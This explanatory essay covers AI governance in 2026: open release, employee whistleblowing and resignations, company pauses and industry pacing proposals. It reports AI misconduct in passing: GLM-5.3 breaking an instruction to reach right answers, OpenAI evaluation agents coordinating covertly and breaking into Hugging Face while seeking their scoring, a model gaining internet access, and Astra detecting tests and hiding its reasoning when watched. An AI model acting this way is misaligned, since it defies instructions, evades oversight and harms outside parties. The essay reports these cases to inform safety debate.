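Open release has benefits. When DeepSeek published R1, independent researchers could do safety research on a model close to the frontier without asking a company's permission. Outsiders can also find faults after release. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Anyone thinking of giving that model more freedom now has a reason to test it first.

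Openness also spreads power. A company or public office with enough hardware can run an open model itself, without sending its data abroad or depending on a supplier that could cut it off. In at least one formal model of competition between developers, full openness slows the race.

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The Next Web quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. It also quotes Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The disagreement is partly about who the defender is, since most hospitals lack expert engineers like Hugging Face's,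 who can put a new model to work during an attack.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, April 2026) argues that restricting open models could make the world less safe. Most countries can't train a leading model. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips needed for AI. For the rest, open models are one of the few ways to build AI capacity of their own. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unauthorised tools and providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can see what they are doing.

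Gomes supports this with evidence from other kinds of restriction. By December 2025, American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. This shows that people evade controls, but not that the controls gave more people dangerous capabilities than having no controls would have. Not publishing a model also differs from taking away something people already have, because nobody can smuggle unreleased weights unless someone steals or leaks them.

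Gomes is more persuasive about models that are already public. No single country can withdraw them, and stopping its own start-ups from publishing would do little to stop releases elsewhere. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models, Mozilla found that seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 were Chinese models with open weights, which would have stayed available under an American ban on open releases.

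Gomes would put safeguards into the chips that run AI models instead of restricting the models themselves. New chips could keep a secure record of large training runs and check in regularly with a licensing authority. Gomes concedes that older chips would stay in use for years and that the plan depends on a few manufacturers. The plan would do least about small models on ordinary computers, which are the easiest for small teams and hobbyists to run.

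The remaining case is the first public release of a dangerous capability, on which Gomes's evidence has little bearing. Holding back at that point gives defenders months to prepare, but it disadvantages researchers and countries without models of their own. A team could reduce that disadvantage by giving some of them supervised access in the meantime.

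## What should employees do when they think their company is taking too much risk?

A hobbyist who decides that a project is too dangerous can end it by stopping work, but when an employee stops, someone else usually takes over. Still, employees of a frontier company see test results and launch plans that outsiders don't, and some can influence a decision before the company makes it. They can press for change from inside, refuse a task, report the problem or resign.

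Employees can lose more than a hobbyist would by taking any of these four options. They owe their employer confidentiality, and much of their pay may come as equity in the company. OpenAI used to have departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024, which could have cost him $2 million, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. OpenAI began to withdraw the agreements only after they became public and people inside and outside the company objected.

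### Pressing from inside

Employees who stay can sometimes change a plan while it is still a draft. William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as intended. During that time, the company drafted its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangers it tests for. The first draft described a "Critical" level of risk, for systems that could endanger all of humanity, but left open whether OpenAI would release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release systems at the top two risk levels unless it first reduced the risk.

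The victory was limited because the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. Saunders felt that management ignored later proposals and eventually resigned, as did many of the others who had spoken up in that discussion.

Staying can also weaken a person's judgement. Saunders came to think that people in a race should decide on their principles and exit strategy early, because colleagues, bad information or deliberate manipulation may sway them later. An employee could write down which test result or broken promise would make them leave, and show the note to a friend outside the company.

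Senior staff can raise concerns publicly and keep their jobs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Junior staff probably have less freedom. The commentator Zvi says in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction risk, mainly through cultural pressure.

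### Refusing a task

An employee who refuses a task avoids doing something they think is wrong and keeps their access and influence. Their manager also has to hear the objection and find someone else. Refusing works best when few people could do the job, or when the task needs a particular person's approval, such as a safety report that its author considers misleading. But the manager may give the work to someone who cares less about the danger, and the result may be worse.

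Refusing one task does little for employees who object to their whole job. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already moving too fast. If he had turned down one assignment, the next would have raised the same problem.

### Reporting, and what the law protects

Employees who report a danger can bring in someone with the power to investigate, and may be able to keep their jobs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. It covers employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

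SB 53 protects the employee's report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other rules, such as those on publishing safety plans. The company may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent the report. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

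This leaves out most engineers who build the models, because risk management isn't their job, and contractors, because they aren't employees. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but a company can take large risks with AI without breaking any law. SB 53 also counts an incident as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify by itself.

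California's SB 53 doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or posts a warning online. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The law would not have covered them if they had been passing a warning to the press.

The protection could also shrink. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. If Congress passed it, companies would have fewer legal duties, so employees could report fewer kinds of violations.

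### The resignations of 2026

People who resign can speak more freely, and nobody can accuse them of profiting from work they condemn. But they lose their access, and what they know soon goes out of date. At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026, some with public warnings, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026).

The best-known resignation was Jacob Coxon's on 8 September. Coxon, who had trained models at Anthropic after working at OpenAI, wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". In Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), he explains why former colleagues carry on. He says many at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

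Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. He considered the risk from present models low, which helps explain why he stayed at the company despite that estimate.

Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who objected that it didn't say what anyone should do. That is a fair criticism of the post as a plan, but a first-hand account can be worth hearing even if it doesn't propose a solution. It is unclear how much leaving cost Coxon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he gave up his equity, but in November Zvi's *AI #195* reported a pledge to donate it, so he may have kept some.

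David Robinson made a more practical complaint about OpenAI in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He argued that OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then fixes them, and that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from those fields and build in enough layers of protection that one human error could not cause a disaster.

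OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. That doesn't answer the point about expertise. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". Another employee, who posts as roon, defended the company's approach, arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, OpenAI learned this through its releases.

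Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 definition of responsible development and later left OpenAI, argued that companies should learn from release what they can't learn any other way, but that releasing a product with known flaws often teaches them nothing extra. "We learn by releasing" is therefore a poor excuse for faults OpenAI already knows about.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, wrote *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that he played down the dangers for years because he loved the work, and asks others to consider whether they are doing the same.

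Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in their leaving, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI, and says it needs people. Still, LawZero gives some of those who leave a place to continue their work. In October, Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against urging staff to quit, a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Zvi, who disagrees with him, summarizes the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander wants a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he thinks the best hope is that the more careful companies get ahead, stop at the dangerous point and use their lead to make AI safe before the others catch up. He argues that they can't do that if everyone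 who cares about safety has left.

Zvi accepts that a mass departure would damage this fallback, but doubts that a few more resignations would. Alexander also gives a really good version of the plan a more than 90% chance of success, which he derives from his own rough estimate of the overall danger. Another critic, Oliver Habryka, thinks it is wild to expect a lead of six to twelve months to be enough.

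In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Alexander's plan on moral grounds. He asks what happens if everyone follows the same rule, since any company that believes it is the responsible one can use the plan as a reason to speed up. Bengio notices the same belief among the American companies, each of which claims that only it will use AI morally. At most one of them can be right, and an employee has little reason to assume that it is their own employer.

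This is a strong objection to racing, but it applies less to someone whose job is to catch dangerous behaviour before a launch. If that person leaves and the launch goes ahead, users are worse off. Coxon and O'Callahan worked on making AI more powerful, so leaving took some help away from the race, even if Google and Anthropic could replace them. A safety researcher has a better reason to stay, provided the company acts on their findings. If the company repeatedly fails to do so, their work mostly makes its launches look more careful than they are.

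Some people can leave the company and keep working on AI safety. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they believe less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

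### Pacing the Frontier

Staff at rival companies tried to escape that trap by acting together. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, they published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately advancing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

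The copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatures late on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The next day, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi) put the count at 1,224. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

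Employees could more simply have asked their own employers to slow down, but a company that slows alone may fall behind less cautious rivals without making the world much safer. Companies would also need a way to check that the others had slowed. Benton adds that companies agreeing among themselves to hold back could face antitrust liability. A government-backed scheme could address all of these problems. Because the request was modest, people could also sign it even if they disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed yet.

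The statement is weak evidence of staff pressure, however. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that the company helped shape the wording. The statement didn't commit any company to immediate changes. Still, nearly a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names, so many may have thought that signing openly carried some risk.

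### Does staff pressure change what companies do?

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on major global problems, calls the record of staff objections and outside scrutiny "pretty remarkable" for the effort involved. He thinks many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and that managers fear losing staff and recruits. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that departures interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues, so even a replaceable employee has some bargaining power.

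The clearest successes are the release commitment that Saunders and colleagues argued for and the withdrawal of OpenAI's exit agreements. In both cases people objected to a specific document, and the company changed it. OpenAI also faced outside criticism over the exit agreements, so it is hard to say how much the staff achieved by themselves.

Public resignations may have influenced voters more than they influenced companies. The pollster David Shor found that the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year, and Zvi links the jump to Coxon's resignation. Even then, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues. Lawmakers also began asking for meetings with critics of the industry, though the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed some lawmakers.

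It is harder to credit staff with slowing development itself. By the time Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models and had cancelled its latest one because of safety problems found in testing. Employees probably found those problems, but as part of their ordinary jobs, and nobody had to resign for the company to act on the results.

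## What makes AI companies careful, and what have they done when care cost time?

Companies face pressure from employees, and also from customers, courts and regulators, whom most industries rely on to keep products safe. Askell and colleagues ask how well these last three work for AI. They believe the people who run companies care about whom their products hurt as well as about profit, but they assume companies care only about profit so that they can study a worst case. They warn that treating companies as selfish can help to make them so.

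### Customers, courts and regulators

Customers reward safety when they can recognise it. If buyers know that a product is risky, they pay less for it or buy something else, and the seller's reputation suffers. AI buyers rarely know how risky a model is. A hospital choosing between two models can compare prices and test scores, but it can't inspect a neural network for hidden faults. Waiting to see which model fails first would put patients at risk in the meantime, and wouldn't help if the first failure were catastrophic. The developer may not know how risky the model is either, so an overconfident company can spend too little on safety without meaning to.

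Courts can make companies pay for harm to outsiders, which the market mostly ignores, though future generations can't sue. Lawsuits work best when a victim can show which product caused the injury, and some AI harms are too diffuse for that. If people gradually lose trust in what they read online, for example, a court can't easily hold one company liable.

Very large harms create another problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is also more than insurers could cover. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. If it cared only about profit, it would refuse to spend $2 billion on removing the risk, even though doing so would prevent $100 billion of expected damage.

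Regulators can act before any harm happens, so they don't depend on what a company can pay afterwards. But they need to know how dangerous a system is, and if they misjudge the danger, their rules will be too strict or too loose. AI companies can relocate fairly easily, which may tempt governments to compete for them with weaker rules.

All three may also be too slow. Customers and courts respond after something has gone wrong, and by then a company that made a sudden leap could be far ahead of everyone else. Askell and colleagues treated this as speculative in 2019, but it now looks closer. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. An outside estimate supports him. METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving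 at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary very critical of the company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score them.

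Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet, perhaps within six to 12 months, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs OpenAI's main rival, so he has some incentive to dwell on the incident. But he also says that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

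The attack put little market pressure on OpenAI, because the victim was an outsider and OpenAI's products still worked for paying customers. The courts may put more pressure on it. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public and that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the case probably depends largely on whether the company should have expected the attack. If California wins, other developers will learn that they can be liable for what a model does during testing, before they sell it.

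The case also shows the limits of liability. When the damage is minimal, compensation alone gives a large company little reason to change, so most of the deterrent would come from penalties and the precedent. If Amodei is right about the next swarm, it could do more damage than its developer could pay for. Any ruling will probably come after the companies have trained several more models. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation, so that a company that obeyed an AI statute would still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Zvi agrees with him on this, though they disagree about much else.

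### When is it worth being careful if rivals may not be?

A company that wants to be careful still has to consider its competitors. Askell and colleagues describe a game between two companies, each of which can cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect, by failing to. They can go on competing in every other way. For one company, let *a* be the payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when:

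*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Cooperation therefore becomes more likely under five conditions:

- **high trust**, so that each expects the other to cooperate (a higher *p*);
- **shared upside**, so that both gain a lot if both are careful (a higher *a*);
- **low exposure**, so that being careful alone costs little (a higher *b*);
- **low advantage**, so that exploiting a careful rival gains little (a lower *c*);
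- **shared downside**, so that both suffer if neither is careful (a lower *d*).

Suppose that a company's payoff is 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 2 if only it is careful, 8 if only its rival is careful and 4 if neither is. Each company should then be careful if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will be. If fines or lost customers reduce the payoff of 8 to 6, a chance of just over a third is enough. But if getting ahead is so valuable that this payoff rises to 12, a company does better by being careless even if it is certain that its rival will be careful, so only a change in the payoffs, not more trust, can make care the better choice.

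AI companies can be careful to different degrees, and they often can't tell what their rivals are doing. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which helps them cooperate because each can retaliate if another breaks its word.

Trust between the frontier companies was limited in late 2026. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. But by 2025 OpenAI's safety framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. However, Alberto's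 *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* records that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's call for pacing in September.

The shared benefit of slowing down depends on what companies could do with the extra time. Amodei thinks another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Writing for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years. If he is right, companies would gain much less from a brief joint slowdown.

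Exposure is high because the leading companies are so close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stops for six weeks could lose much of its lead. Companies this close also gain more by defecting, since saving a little time can change who is in front. If AI speeds up AI research, the company in front may pull further ahead.

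The companies come closest to meeting the condition of shared downside, where one company's accident hurts them all. The Hugging Face attack alarmed people about the whole industry, and a worse accident would probably bring tougher rules for everyone. But that prospect restrains only companies that take the danger seriously, since a company that thinks its rivals are exaggerating it will see less to lose.

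The main obstacle therefore seems to be the value of a lead, more than the companies' distrust of one another. Friendly statements can improve trust but do very little to change what a lead is worth.

### A race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his strategy for making carelessness less profitable a "Race to the Top". A company shows that a responsible practice is workable, publishes its methods and attracts people who value them, so that other companies feel they have to match it.

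Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This could matter because Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, but the account is Amodei's own and he gives no figures for how often rivals changed anything. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates may name the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

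Two of the better-documented examples show that AI companies sometimes copy a rival's good behaviour, and that OpenAI can go first as well as Anthropic. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI followed. In November OpenAI published a measure of its training progress that companies usually keep secret. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's equivalent curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

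Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. If even the best company's practices are far from adequate, as Zvi believes, the improvement in safety practices isn't worth the faster race to superintelligence. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the strategy still works to some extent for a company in second place.

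That last point weakens the case for staying in front, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should drop out. A company far behind the frontier could win over fewer recruits and would have less evidence that careful development can succeed commercially. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's example has improved safety elsewhere or how much its products have hurried its rivals, so weighing the two is mostly a matter of judgement.

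### What the companies held back

One of Anthropic's biggest sacrifices was to restrict access to Claude Mythos. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice. On 18 August, about four weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)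 says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. According to NDTV Profit, the company said the September pause had a "real competitive cost".

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into that pause and ten days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. The launch date may have been set long before, but OpenAI's customers could try a new rival model while OpenAI's training was paused.

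A pause also doesn't guarantee a careful release. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, outside testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Astra also wrote out much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. If that account is right, OpenAI released Astra without adequate evidence that it was safe.

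On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

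The 14-day rule that Amodei announced alongside the delay addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety research.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from work on new capabilities to safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were making a similar move. This may matter more than the delay, since those people could otherwise have spent the six weeks making the next model stronger.

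Rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model when Zvi wrote *AI #197* in early December. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The delay affected a model that customers would not have seen for some time, not the products Anthropic was already selling.

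### What did six weeks achieve?

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but the postponement would still be much shorter than the delay, because Anthropic's research continues, including smaller experiments, and the large training run can use what the researchers learn in the meantime.

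The estimate comes from a very uncertain model and measures only one benefit of waiting. Anthropic gave better security as a main reason for the delay. If the company uses the six weeks to stop someone from stealing the next model's weights, the delay could be very worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

The 14-day rule attracted less attention than the delay but could slow AI development more. Lifland estimates that applying the rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would postpone full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the wait absurdly short. Even with the six further generations of Claude he supposes, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

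Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, but the rise is very weak evidence of what investors think of safety delays. Anthropic had joined the stock market only 11 days earlier, and the price had dipped below its starting level of $83 the week before. The index company MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced some funds to buy them. And investors had already been told about the delay. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's stock-market listing documents disclosed it on 26 October as something that might cost the company revenue.

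Outsiders also have no good way to check the delay. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new training run begin. A false statement in the listing documents could get the company into legal trouble, so its critics accept that it probably did postpone something. They have less reason to rely on the 14-day rule, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and hasn't said that anyone will inspect the records.

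Evaluators inside the company could fill much of this gap. They could look at which computing jobs used a new model in its first two weeks, and ask about any that seemed to be improving its successor. They would need to see the records and be free to publish what they found. Zvi says companies have so far given less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. For the public version of METR's report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

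### Three proposals for a limit

Anthropic's Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In November he and OpenAI's leaders proposed different ways to limit the whole industry.

| Proposal | What it would limit | When companies could go further | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Using a new frontier model to build more capable ones | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency required it | A government agency |
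| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | How well models predict text, alongside other measures | After a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Developers; he names no referee |
| Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | How far AI exceeds human intelligence | As safety methods and human abilities improve | Shared standards; they name no enforcer |

Amodei's waiting period would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, and give people time to study each new model before it is used that way. He also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked only for power over deployment. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months. The rule would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so an agency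 would still have to decide which models those are.

Pachocki's proposal offers a way to measure that. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* explains that the company tracks how well each model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, averaged over the text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99 on OpenAI's own computer code, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, equivalent to 2.1 tokens, began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

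Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as finding a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

He concedes that this measure misses progress made after pretraining, and OpenAI's history shows how serious that omission is. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models improved enormously in that time because OpenAI trained them to reason. An industry-wide cap on perplexity near GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress. Kaplan likewise calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

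Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never predicted the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit was relaxed. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a flawed standard can be improved and would slow development in the meantime.

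Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes Altman and Brockman's argument that even perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They would require developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing successive thresholds, set using perplexity and other tests. But they give no numbers or dates, so no company could break this requirement yet.

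Amodei's plan has an advantage here because a law would bind companies that don't want to cooperate. The others would then give up much less by being careful, although some critics suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that protect them. The plans could also be combined, so that a test such as perplexity helps decide when the waiting period applies. Until Congress acts, the companies have only their own promises and the voluntary commitments in September's White House Accord.

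### How outsiders rate those promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 assessment that found weak evidence of public consultation, scored the written safety plans of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from established risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%.

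The scores rate companies' documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The scores also predate the pauses of 2026. But companies generally hadn't specified the capabilities at which they would stop development, and this gap, one of the most common, matters a great deal for those pauses. It left OpenAI and Anthropic free to decide for themselves when to stop and when to start again, and nobody outside could show that they had stopped too late.

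## What does responsible AI development ask of states?

A company can set limits for itself, but only a government can make every company in a country follow the same ones. Governments also have their own interests in AI, because they buy it, fund its development and compete over it with other governments. These roles give them different reasons to move cautiously or quickly.

### One government, four roles

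A state that builds and buys AI wants it to work for its soldiers, tax offices and hospitals. It should test these systems at least as strictly as it expects companies to test theirs, since citizens can't switch to another army or tax office. It can also fund safety research that earns no company a profit, as Canada and Germany did when they backed LawZero, and make rules to protect outsiders whose interests buyers and sellers ignore. Because it competes with other states, it also wants its own developers to win.

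Rivalry is prominent in government publications on AI. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* is officially called "Winning the Race". In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a group of governments call AI a transformative force for their long-term prosperity and tie trustworthy systems to their shared security. Governments seeking growth and security have reason to move quickly. They can more easily show voters a new industry or weapon than an accident that careful testing prevented.

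Sometimes the same official acts for the state as both a buyer of AI and a rule-maker. Emil Michael, the US defence department's under secretary for research and engineering, led its side of a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military AI. He is also a vice-chair of the White House task force that agrees safety deadlines with AI companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is director of national intelligence, and intelligence agencies also buy AI. The roles can conflict because a rule-maker may have to impose restrictions that a buyer doesn't want. Governments can give the two roles to different bodies. In 1974 the US Congress voted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

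States also differ from companies in that no higher authority can enforce rules on them. A court can fine a company that breaks the law, but a state can refuse to sign a treaty, and if it signs and cheats, other states can do little except complain, retaliate or cheat as well. A government that holds back on AI therefore can't be sure that its rivals will do the same, and it may fear losing a war as well as market share.

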